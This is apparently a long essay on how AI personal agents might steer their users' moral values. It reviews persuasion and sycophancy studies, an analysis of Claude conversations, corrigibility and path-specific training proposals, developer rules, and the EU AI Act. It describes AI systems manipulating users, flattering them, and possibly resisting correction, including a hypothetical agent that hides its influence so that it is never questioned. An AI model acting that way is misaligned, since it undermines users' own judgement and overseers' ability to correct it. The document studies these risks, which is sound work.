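In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl looked at awareness more directly by giving people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions. Its advice swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had swayed them. The dilemma is artificial and the model is long out of date, but people are probably no better now at recognising what has influenced them.

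Warning people about an AI's bias may not protect them much from it. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had told them about the bias beforehand. This matters for personal agents because they do a lot of writing. If the daughter's agent drafts a stern email to her brother and she sends it, she may come to agree with the email, even if a notice warned her that the assistant may be biased.

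### AI and human persuaders

Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from an AI may outlast influence from people. They compare their result with a 2014 study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu, in which people adjusted their opinions to match other people's, but the effect lasted no more than three days.

The comparison is unfair because conforming to other people's opinions is different from spending five minutes discussing your own answer with someone who responds to what you say. A human persuader who did the same might have had an equally lasting effect, but the Hong Kong experiment included none.

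Teng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information about the people it was debating, was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

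The donations are useful evidence because giving money is an action, and most of the other experiments measure only opinions. But the donations don't show what the donors now believe, since people sometimes give because an appeal was moving and think no differently about charity the next day.

The result with GPT-4 is more worrying for a personal agent, because the agent will have a detailed record of its user. The chatbot in Hong Kong had only one rating and what the participant said in five minutes.

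### When the AI takes the user's side

An AI can also affect someone's moral judgement by agreeing with it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers made people who were in a conflict with someone else more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as higher in quality.

That is a change in moral judgement, because "I was in the right" is a claim about who wronged whom. The user supplied the direction in which the AI pushed, so nobody else had to choose one.

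The study measured what people said they were willing to do, and people who say they won't apologise sometimes do. Even so, it describes a likely way for the daughter's agent to cause harm. She complains about her brother, the agent agrees, and she puts off ringing him, so the father's care depends on two people who aren't speaking.

Teng and colleagues' method would have trouble detecting sycophancy because it measures changes in ratings. A sycophantic agent might make the daughter more confident in her judgement without changing it. If she rated her brother's behaviour 8 both before and after the conversation, the method would record no influence. Researchers who want to measure sycophancy need to ask people how confident they are, what they would say to the other person, and whether they can still explain the other person's point of view.

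### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments show how an AI can affect people's judgements in conversations set up by researchers. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often something similar might happen in ordinary use.

AI models screened and graded the conversations, and no researcher read through them. A small model first discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The grades cover only potential distortion because a transcript rarely shows what someone's real values were or what they did next.

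For value judgements, the grade depends mainly on whether the user hands moral questions over to the AI. The table pairs examples from the grading model's instructions with frequencies from Anthropic's research summary.

| Grade | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | A user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The AI asks what worries her, and she works out her own answer. | Most conversations |
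| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates. The AI says that it was disrespectful and immature. | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | A user wants to study art and his parents want engineering. The AI tells him that his parents are right and he should listen to them. | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | A user asks more than 40 times, in different contexts, whether the AI thinks he is a good person. | About 1 in 2,100 |

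About 1 in 190 conversations (7,883) were graded moderate or severe for value judgements. Most often, the AI had judged someone's character, typically that of a person in the user's life. For example, it called partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side. Users nearly always asked for these judgements, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with them.

Anthropic says that users give up their judgement voluntarily and are not passively manipulated. This is true but incomplete, because a woman who asks an AI whether she is wrong has asked for an honest opinion but hasn't agreed to a confident verdict on a man based only on her complaints about him.

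The grades are rough. When the researchers checked them against one person's labels for 50 conversations, the model gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. One grade is a big difference here, since moderate cases are about ten times as common as severe ones. The frequencies also cover only one week of Claude use, and people may use other chatbots quite differently.

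### Distortion and moral learning

People often learn about morality by talking to others, so a measure of distortion has to allow for that. Sharma and colleagues do this by instructing graders to consider who does the reasoning. If the AI offers several perspectives or asks what matters to the user, and she works towards a position, the conversation counts as harmless even if she changes her mind. Disagreeing with the AI also improves the grade. The grade gets worse if she repeatedly asks for verdicts, if a lot is at stake, if the AI sounds certain, or if she says she trusts its judgement more than her own. Reassurance during a crisis, such as telling someone that her husband's affair doesn't make her stupid, is exempt.

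The instructions also cover advice that appeals to values. An AI that says "take the job because you said you value stability" is applying the user's own value. If it says "take the job because it pays more", it is assuming that money should come first, which the user may never have said. This distinction is a useful test for a personalised agent. The agent could remind the lapsed vegetarian of something she had told it, but it would be adding its own premise if it relied on a value it had only inferred from her silence.

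Judging influence by who does the reasoning is sensible and avoids having to decide which moral conclusions are correct, but it can miss some kinds of influence. The chatbot in Hong Kong asked for people's reasons, didn't lecture them and never gave a verdict. A model grading those transcripts would probably have marked most of them "none" or "mild", even though the chatbot was changing people's ratings. The slant was in which points it raised, which is hard to see in a single conversation.

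The instructions also exclude cases where the AI simply endorses the user's own value judgements, since the user had already made them. If the daughter calls her brother selfish and the agent says that her frustration makes sense, the exchange isn't counted. It counts only if the agent makes a confident judgement of its own, for example that he has exploited her for years. But Cheng and colleagues found that agreement alone can make people less willing to repair a conflict, so the figure of 1 in 190 leaves out much of the influence that a personal agent might have.

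The figure could also be too high. Someone who asks an AI several times whether she was selfish to miss her sister's wedding may also ask her mother and two friends, and then make up her own mind, but the grade would be the same as if she had relied on the AI alone.

### What users' ratings can tell us

Claude users tend to give a thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their judgement, but these ratings don't show whether anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases where harm had occurred. In the main sample, they found people who had acted on false beliefs and people who regretted sending messages the AI had written, but no confirmed case of distorted value judgements.

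The method may have missed some cases, because it depends on users saying in the same conversation that something has gone wrong. A person whose values have shifted may think her judgement has improved. The researchers compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those that the model flagged as actual distortions of value judgement got fewer thumbs-up than usual. The model found these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings are expected and do not show that people like handing over their moral judgement at first and regret it afterwards. The researchers also could not find a single clear example on which to check this part of their method.

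Sharma and colleagues tested what training might reward, using a scoring model of the kind used to train Claude. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited bad answers, such as ones where a user asks to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to get bad answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made little difference to how often Claude took over the user's judgement. So the scoring model didn't reward this behaviour as strongly as users' ratings might suggest. It didn't reliably discourage the behaviour either, so a company that wanted an agent to leave moral decisions to its user would have to train for that separately.

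People's willingness to follow advice is a poor guide to its quality. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues whose main result is given in its title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

### Questions against recommendations

Philosophers who prefer a Socratic assistant expect questions to leave people freer than recommendations do. The Hong Kong experiment gives them a reason to worry, because its chatbot worked largely by asking questions and still moved people in the direction the researchers had chosen. But no group received plain recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether those would have moved people more, or whether people who answered questions understood their new view any better than people given recommendations would have.

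Neither Teng and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of the same agent talking to someone for months and remembering everything. The Hong Kong follow-up ended after 16 days, and the study of Claude treated each conversation separately, even if one person had several. The daughter's agent could mention the dangers of the stairs once a week for a year. Each conversation would look harmless, and there would be no single point at which to compare judgements before and after.

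The studies also didn't establish whether anyone's judgement had improved. Researchers could investigate this by telling participants afterwards which way the chatbot had been pushing, showing them the considerations it had left out, and asking for one more rating. Participants who had found the chatbot's reasons good could keep their new rating. If most went back to their old one, that would suggest the chatbot had steered them more than it had taught them.

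## Rules meant to keep an agent from steering a person's values

After a study, researchers can tell participants which way a chatbot was pushing them. Nobody will do that after each of the daughter's conversations, so developers have to restrain her agent in advance to keep it from steering her values. They can change what its training rewards or write rules for it to follow. Legislators can also ban some kinds of influence.

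AI safety researchers have mostly worked on which behavior to reward in training. This is awkward because a training score has to be a number, even if nobody can define manipulation exactly.

### Penalising any departure from silence

In 2024 Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed a formula for an AI system that stays open to correction by its principal. Part of the formula compares the principal's values after the AI has acted with the values she would have had if it had done nothing (the silence baseline). It rates their similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Harms multiplies this similarity by a measure of how much power the AI has given its principal, so an agent would not raise its overall score by doubling its contribution to her power if doing so halved the similarity.

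A simpler version subtracts a penalty for every change. Suppose a user asks her agent how farms treat pigs. The numbers below are invented.

| What the agent does | Chance that she gives up meat | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10% | 0 |
| Gives a true account of farming | 30% | 20 points |
| Gives a guilt-laden account | 50% | 40 points |

The penalty correctly scores the guilt-laden account worse than the true one. But silence scores better than both, so an agent trained on this penalty alone wouldn't answer her. A vague answer that left her at 10% would also incur no penalty. The penalty for a true answer is larger when the user knew less beforehand, so the rule most discourages honest answers to the people who have the most to learn. A user who had already read about pig farms wouldn't change her mind on hearing the facts again, so the agent could tell her everything without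 penalty.

Harms offered the comparison as a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes thought that Harms had understated the problem, since plain facts can change what a person wants.

Harms replied that he meant only the things people want for their own sake, not their plans for getting them. Once, while driving home, he learned that an accident had closed the road and took a detour, but he still wanted to get home. In the same way, an agent could tell a user who already cares about animals how a farm keeps its pigs, and she might stop buying its bacon without any change in her values. According to Harms, the agent shouldn't tell her intense stories about suffering pigs that make her care more about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might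 have overstated his objection, though he still doesn't know how to train an AI on a distinction this abstract.

Harms's reply keeps the rule from penalizing a lot of ordinary advice, but it helps less with moral questions. If the agent describes what nights are like in an understaffed care home, the daughter may now care more about safety, or she may have cared all along and not known what was at stake, and she might not be able to tell which. The rule also counts changes that she asked for, so if she wants help taking her brother's side of the argument more seriously, it penalizes the agent for succeeding.

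The silence baseline also includes other people's influence on the daughter. Suppose a care home's salesman is about to persuade her that loving children pay for the premium suite. If the agent does nothing, she will come to believe him, so warning her about him would move her away from the baseline. Harms accepts this objection and adds that, taken to the extreme, the rule could lead an AI to manipulate its principal on the salesman's behalf.

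His partial remedy is to shorten the comparison and ask what she would value if the agent froze for a minute. The baseline is then roughly her current values, which the agent can help her defend. But some influence takes months to work and would hardly show up in a one-minute comparison.

Another possibility is to give the agent an allowance of influence for each request. Someone who asks to learn about philosophy presumably expects it to affect her a little, so the agent could influence her as much as an ordinary lesson would. Harms thinks something like this might work, but worries about how an agent would use the allowance. In the farming example, an allowance of 20 points would permit the true account, but it would also permit a milder appeal to guilt.

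Harms has since withdrawn the formula for a different reason. In some circumstances, its measure of power rewards an AI for ruining the world. He still favours training AI systems to be correctable above all else, but essentially no experiments have followed his proposal, according to the notes to an interview with him recorded in October 2025.

### Removing the reason to steer

An agent might also leave its user's values alone if it had nothing to gain from changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe how to train an agent without this incentive. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as people's preferences and political beliefs.

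The method starts from a causal diagram showing two ways the agent's action can affect its reward. The agent can find a better care home, which the daughter rates more highly, or it can raise her rating by changing what she wants. Ordinary training rewards the agent for both, while a path-specific objective rewards it only for finding a better home.

To calculate this reward, developers choose a default action, such as giving a plain list of homes, and estimate what the daughter's values would have been if the agent had taken it. They then score each real action by those values. In another invented example, the agent can find a home near her father's friends, or find a cheap one and persuade her that only the price matters.

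| How the developers score the result | Home near his friends | Cheap home, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she ends up with | 7 | 9 |
| By the values she would have had anyway | 7 | 4 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to persuade her. Under the path-specific objective, persuasion does not increase the agent's reward, and the cheap home gets the low score she would originally have given it.

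Unlike Harms's penalty, this approach does not penalize the agent for changing her values. The agent can answer a question about pig farming truthfully even if the answer turns her into a vegetarian. However, it is also not penalized for giving the guilt-laden account. It has no reason to choose that account for its effect on her, but it might still do so because the account is shorter.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate path-specific objectives with a simulated agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent does. If the person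 falls in by accident, though, this agent will take the short way.

Their second simulation is closer to a personal agent. A recommender system shows articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. The system earns a point for each click, so it gains from making users' tastes more predictable. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and accuracy didn't fall meaningfully. Even a system that picked articles at random caused some drift, because seeing any article changed users' interests.

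So the method is safe only if the user's values are "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to change for the worse unless somebody is trying to change them. They compare such values to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear arguments from every side. The daughter's opinion of her brother may not be stable, because she talks about him mostly to her agent. Three months of its sympathy could harden her against him even if the agent gained nothing from that.

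These rules are also hard to apply. Experiments can measure how much of an agent's reward came through a particular route only when the effect shows up in a single step. For other effects, developers need a simulation or further assumptions. A simulated recommender has ten kinds of user with known tastes, but nobody has an accurate simulation of the daughter. Developers also have to decide which parts of her mind are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If her beliefs about night staffing count as delicate, the agent gains nothing from correcting them.

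### Whether a good teacher can be indifferent

That last problem is close to Byrnes's main objection. He thinks nobody can explain a new and unintuitive idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. He wants an AI to be like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. But such an AI is trying to change people's beliefs, which affect what they want. If it didn't care what they ended up believing, he expects its explanations would be useless.

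One commenter on his post replies that an AI could aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments without aiming for them to agree. The commenter says that if someone fully understands an argument and still rejects it because of a prior conviction, the AI should not press it further.

This seems workable for much of what a personal agent does. Suppose the agent explains to the daughter why her father is more likely to fall at night. It could then check whether she can say what makes nights riskier and what would reduce the risk. She might answer both questions correctly and still decide to keep her promise. If developers reward the agent for her answers and not for her decision, it has no incentive to keep arguing.

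The questions would have to be the same whatever she decided. Otherwise the agent could treat her disagreement as proof that she hadn't understood, and keep explaining until she gave in. The agent should also ask her for the best case against the argument, because she could perfectly understand an argument that is one-sided or wrong. Another commenter points out that a religious believer or conspiracy theorist who is eager to be understood looks a lot like Byrnes's nerd.

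The distinction is weakest where understanding involves feeling. Some people would say the daughter hasn't understood her father's loneliness unless it moves her. If they are right, an agent that tries to help her understand it is also trying to change what she cares about. The agent could still describe his Sundays accurately and stop there, without checking whether the description moved her.

Byrnes worries about a much more capable AI that explains discoveries no human has made. People might not know what to ask to check whether they had understood its explanations. The daughter can check her understanding of staffing levels against an inspection report, so the reply is stronger for her agent than for the AI Byrnes has in mind.

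A third commenter suggests that an AI that foresees a bad decision should say so openly rather than choose a framing that steers people away from it. The daughter's agent could tell her once that it thinks the cheap home is a mistake, and give its reasons. She would then know its opinion and could allow for it.

### Limiting the agent's impact

Changing what a person wants tends to have large consequences. If the daughter stops caring about the promise, her father moves house, her brother may stop speaking to her, and her nights are free again. Developers might therefore penalise an agent for any large effect and hope that the penalty covers changes to people's values.

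Byrnes objects that good advice has large effects too. If the home near the park has just failed an inspection, telling the daughter could change her plans completely, so an agent with a strict limit on its impact would have a reason not to tell her. If the limit applied to each message, it would still allow a slightly gloomy remark about the stairs every evening, because the remark has almost no effect on any one day.

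He is equally doubtful about a related method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. He thinks it assumes that people choose freely, when their choices have causes that an AI could influence.

Impact limits are better suited to what an agent does than to what it tells its user. It makes sense to stop an agent from signing a two-year contract or emptying a bank account without permission, whether or not there was any manipulation. This protects the father if the agent has misjudged his daughter, and it gives her a chance to reconsider, but it doesn't protect her judgement while she does so.

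### Learning from people's judgements

Developers could have the agent learn from examples which kinds of influence people consider good or bad, instead of giving it a formula. People easily recognise many cases of manipulation, so the agent might learn to avoid those without anyone having to define the term. Harms favours starting with uncontroversial examples from a narrow set of tasks. The AI would learn to do nothing outside those tasks until its developers had gradually widened the range.

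Byrnes worries that an AI can change the judgements it is learning from. Suppose the daughter's agent asks her each month whether its advice has been fair. In January she objects to its remarks about her brother. By June she has heard so many of them that they seem accurate, and she approves. The agent has followed her judgement throughout. The same thing could happen to a whole society's idea of fair persuasion.

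Another commenter thinks the user can prevent this by telling the AI not to influence her in any way that she would call manipulative, and to report borderline cases. The commenter imagines an AI that is fond of pink ponies. When its user asks about its influence, it admits that it plans to keep describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, and she can tell it to stop. Someone replied that an AI which wanted ponies enough would have a reason to make sure that she never asked, or that someone less suspicious asked instead. It would also still be influencing her, in whatever ways she failed to catch.

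It seems a good idea for an agent with no strong aims of its own to report borderline cases. A count is harder to slant than a description of the agent's motives, so the daughter's agent could tell her that it has mentioned the stairs nine times this month and the cost of care twice.

Developers could also use judgements that the agent hasn't influenced. They might record the daughter's standards for fair influence before she starts using the agent, or show some of its conversations to people who have never used it. Recorded standards can become outdated, which is Lang's Anchoring Problem again. Outside judges avoid this problem, but they would have to read some very private conversations.

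### What developers tell their models

Companies also write down in ordinary language how their models should behave. Anthropic uses a constitution at various stages of training Claude. Its announcement of the current version, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the document as the final authority on Claude's behavior.

In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant, and it should never exploit psychological weaknesses. By this standard, the agent may ask the daughter to picture how lonely her father is on Sundays, but it may not wear her down with warnings at bedtime.

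Under the constitution's broader standard for autonomy, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to think independently. Askell and Carlsmith reason that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to stay undogmatic on moral questions and to treat ethics as something people are still working out. By default, it should also keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself.

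The rules also include a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An agent that told the daughter about three neglectful care homes and left out eleven good ones would fail this test, because the method would stop working once she knew about it.

The test is less useful when the influence is open, like the nightly reminders about falls, or unplanned, like habitual agreement. It also relies on the model's account of itself, and Anthropic has warned in its own research that such accounts can't be trusted much, according to an article on Lawfare, a legal and policy site. Developers could apply the test themselves by showing users what the agent left out and asking whether they mind.

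OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, says models should help users make their own best decisions. It adds that models should avoid steering users with an agenda, try to understand their goals, and give critical feedback where appropriate.

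Under the Spec, steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasising some viewpoints while leaving out others. This would cover the agent that left out eleven care homes, regardless of how comfortable it was. On moral questions, the model should generally explain the reasoning behind different positions rather than impose its own. It should still say plainly that atrocities such as slavery and genocide are wrong.

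Both documents give a personal agent good instructions for ordinary conversations, but applying them still takes judgement. "Balanced" advice about the promise depends on which considerations deserve a mention, and a model that has learned from one user's history may rank the ones she already favours as most relevant. The companies also write, interpret and revise these rules themselves, so the rules don't protect a user the way a legal duty of loyalty would.

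### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union some manipulation by AI is illegal. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its first ban covers an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
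- **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Decision.** This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

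Suppose a personal agent invents a deadline to get the daughter to sign for a home she can't afford. If she loses her savings, the first ban probably applies. If the agent targets her father and exploits his dementia, the second may also apply.

Most of the influence that should worry a user falls below these thresholds. An agent that gradually turned her against her brother might not change any single decision that anyone could identify, and a court might not consider the quarrel significant harm. The user who gives up meat after a guilt-laden account has taken a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken, but that decision has hardly harmed her. Because Article 5 only protects people's decisions from serious damage, it doesn't protect their values from change.

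It is also unclear how the first ban treats manipulation that nobody planned. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the ban can apply to a technique that distorts behaviour even if the company intended neither the distortion nor significant harm. But the technique still has to be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative. A company whose model had learned to flatter people because they liked flattery could argue that the manipulation was not purposeful.

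### Whether models comply

There is limited evidence on whether agents follow these rules. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies on *HumanAgencyBench*, which has six measures of how well an assistant supports its user's control over her own life, including whether it avoids manipulating her values. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

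This result is surprising for a company that pays so much attention to manipulation, though it predates the current constitution. Language models also wrote the users' questions and graded the answers, and they may not distinguish honest disagreement from manipulation the way a user would. A model that often contradicts people could score badly on this measure and still be a good advisor.

Anthropic's own figures are more encouraging. They show Claude becoming less sycophantic about relationships, but users can't easily check them or compare them across companies. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes public tests of which AI systems most reliably avoid bias, sycophancy and manipulation, but reports no results.

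Training a model on good values may also have unwanted effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the values expressed by each answer in four existing collections of paired answers. They then trained eight small open models to favour answers expressing one chosen value, and repeated this for 15 values, including honesty, empathy and open-mindedness. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any of the 15 made them sound more human, validate their users more and become more sycophantic.

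These models were much smaller than the ones behind commercial agents, and the experiment didn't test any company's rules. Also, when people checked a sample of the answers labelled as empathetic, they agreed with the label only 38% of the time. Still, the result is a reason for developers to measure sycophancy again after every change meant to make an agent kinder. An agent trained to be more understanding towards the daughter might also become quicker to agree that her brother is selfish.

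## Conclusions a person would reach anyway

Even if developers train an agent carefully, people may disagree about whether it has steered its user. When the daughter's brother accuses her agent of making her care less about the promise, her best friend might reply that she would have come to care less without it. One proposal turns this reply into a test based on what the user would conclude alone, given ample time and good conditions for thinking (the reflection baseline). Under this test, an influence is counsel if it moves her toward that conclusion and manipulation if it moves her away.

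In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, although he doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at anything so abstract. Unlike a penalty for any departure from silence, it lets an agent change its user's mind. If she had a free year, enough sleep and all the facts, the daughter might decide that a promise to a healthy man no longer binds her now that he is frail. If so, an agent that explains how his needs have changed is counselling her, while one that uses her guilt to get her to keep him at home is manipulating her.

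But the free year might have led her to keep the promise. In that case, the test would classify the honest explanation as manipulation if it persuaded her to choose a care home, and playing on her guilt as counsel. Because the test considers only the direction of the influence, even an agent that invented a fall to hurry her toward the conclusion she would have reached anyway would pass. The test therefore needs a separate rule against lies and pressure. With that rule, the baseline could still help in judging influence that is truthful but slanted.

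### Two less demanding tests

The reflection baseline differs from what the user would conclude in ordinary life without the AI. In ordinary life, the daughter has broken nights and a brother who cancels, so she might never hear of respite care, in which a home looks after her father for two weeks while she rests. An agent that mentioned it would change her conclusion, but a good advisor ought to mention it. The reflection baseline permits this, because with ample time she would have found out about it herself.

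Another common test is whether the user approves of the influence afterwards. Successful brainwashing passes this test because it also changes the standards the user judges by. Suppose an agent secretly tries to cut the daughter off from her brother. At the start, she loves him and thinks that a good advisor tells her both sides. If the agent only turns her cold toward him, she still wants to hear both sides, so she is furious when a friend shows her what the agent has been doing. If the agent also convinces her that a true friend always takes her side, the same evidence makes her grateful to it.

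The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about any process that people judge by the values it gave them. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he expects that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could also get you to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Judging advice by whether the person later approves of it can also rule out good advice. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and married if she stays single. The daughter could easily be in the same position. She may wish she had kept her father with her if he moves into a home, and wish she had chosen the home if he stays. She would then disapprove of the agent's advice whichever option it had recommended.

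Byrnes suggests that the user judge an influence before it happens rather than afterwards. This stops a brainwashed user from approving her own brainwashing, but it relies on her present standards, which may be the ones she needs help to question.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers have long judged people's aims by what those people would want if they knew more. Loeb (1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. The new desire seems better than the old one, and the information seems to be the reason.

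In 1986 Peter Railton developed this thought into a theory that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* defends a similar account of reasons for action. Rosati (1995) calls theories like Railton's ideal advisor accounts, because they appeal to what a perfectly informed version of a person would advise her to pursue. Unlike Firth's ideal observer, who is the same for everyone, the ideal advisor is different for each person.

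These theories mostly concern what is good for a person, not what she owes to other people. The daughter's ideal advisor might tell her that she would be happier with her nights free, but that wouldn't settle whether she may break her promise to get them.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a much more ambitious use of the idea, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act on those wishes where they agreed. The reflection baseline is more modest, since it is used only to judge an agent's influence on one user and leaves the decisions to her. Byrnes wonders whether it would stay that modest, because an agent trying to bring its user to her ideal conclusion might treat her present objections as mistakes she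 would eventually correct, and so resist being corrected.

The main objections to ideal advisors apply to the baseline too. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. According to Murphy (1999), the objection is that full information removes limitations that shape people's capacity to value things. For example, the daughter may treasure her afternoons with her father partly because she doesn't know how many are left. A version of her who knew the exact number, and how each would go, might not treasure them in the same way, and it isn't obvious that the informed version would be right.

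Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who has full information and would need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it. This being wants to fill the world with mirror-like machines that bounce light in complex patterns, while Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. The being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms he understands. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being sees something precious that he has missed or its values have simply become alien to his own.

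Rosati objects that the fully informed self may have no authority over the actual person. According to Norlin (1995), she thinks that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. She also argues that these theories identify a person with her current motivations, so they can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to be. The daughter might want to be patient even though hardly anything currently moves her to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating such ideals as part of a person's motivations. That seems fair, and it brings ideal advisors closer to Lang's aspirational self. It doesn't help with the galaxy-sized brain, because the daughter can't use her ideal of patience to decide whether to trust an advisor she can't understand.

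A personal agent could avoid the most extreme versions by imagining a smaller improvement, such as giving the daughter a free year to think. She would still be recognisably herself. But somebody would have to decide how long she gets, what she reads and whom she talks to, and her conclusion may depend on those choices.

### When the order of arguments decides

Chance affects what people end up valuing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and fall in with libertarians. If you had met someone else that month, you might now hold different views. Carlsmith thinks the order in which people learn things could still matter even if they eventually learned everything.

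Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daughter could think about her promise 100 times. Each time she starts afresh, alone, with ample time and the same facts and arguments. Only the order of the arguments varies, randomly. She concludes 55 times that the promise still binds her and 45 times that it doesn't. The table also shows what might happen if an agent chose which argument she heard first.

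| How the arguments begin | Promise binds | Promise no longer binds |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without the agent | 55 | 45 |
| The agent always begins with her father's fear of care homes | 90 | 10 |
| The agent always begins with her exhaustion | 20 | 80 |

If the baseline is whatever she concludes most often, then beginning with her father's fear is counsel and beginning with her exhaustion is manipulation. Yet both use the same method, and each changes the outcome of 35 reflections. If just six of the original 55 had gone the other way, the labels would swap. Whether an agent helps or wrongs someone shouldn't depend on such a small difference.

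On a better reading, the baseline is the odds of her reaching each conclusion. Every reflection already includes all the arguments, so an agent that raises the odds of one conclusion from 55 to 90 percent can't have done it by telling her something new. It has steered her, even though she would reach that conclusion more often anyway. On this reading, both of the agent's openings are wrong.

The agent still has to put one argument first, because the daughter will have this conversation only once. It could choose the order at random, which wouldn't change the odds of her reaching each conclusion but would leave her view of the promise more or less to chance. She would be better off if the agent gave her all the arguments, told her that her answer may depend on which she hears first, and then went through them again in reverse order.

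The agent shouldn't tell her that she would keep the promise if she thought it through, because in 45 of the 100 reflections she did think it through and didn't keep it. It also shouldn't use the 55 reflections in which she kept it to break a tie when she hesitates. If the split had been 97 to 3, the agent could fairly mention where she would probably end up, as long as it presented this as a prediction and gave her the reasons.

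She might also decide, in 97 of the 100 reflections, that her brother can't keep the promise by leaving every night to her. The agent could then bring up the nights with some confidence, whatever she decides about the promise. Yudkowsky's AI would similarly act only where people's wishes agree. Carlsmith expects to find patterns in what most of a person's imagined selves value, even when those selves disagree.

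### What realists and anti-realists make of the split

A moral realist who thinks there is a right answer about the promise will say that at least 45 of the reflections, and perhaps 55, reached the wrong one. The realist will treat the split mainly as evidence that the daughter's thinking about promises is unreliable. If the 45 are right, an agent that uses good reasons to bring her to their conclusion has helped her, even though she would more often than not have concluded otherwise on her own.

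Byrnes doubts that ideal reflection would lead everyone to the truth, which is a serious problem for the baseline. If ample time to reflect would only make Lang's sincere eugenicist surer of his views, then by this test someone who talks him out of forced sterilisation has manipulated him. A realist can reply that the test measures the wrong thing, because good influence leads people toward what is true.

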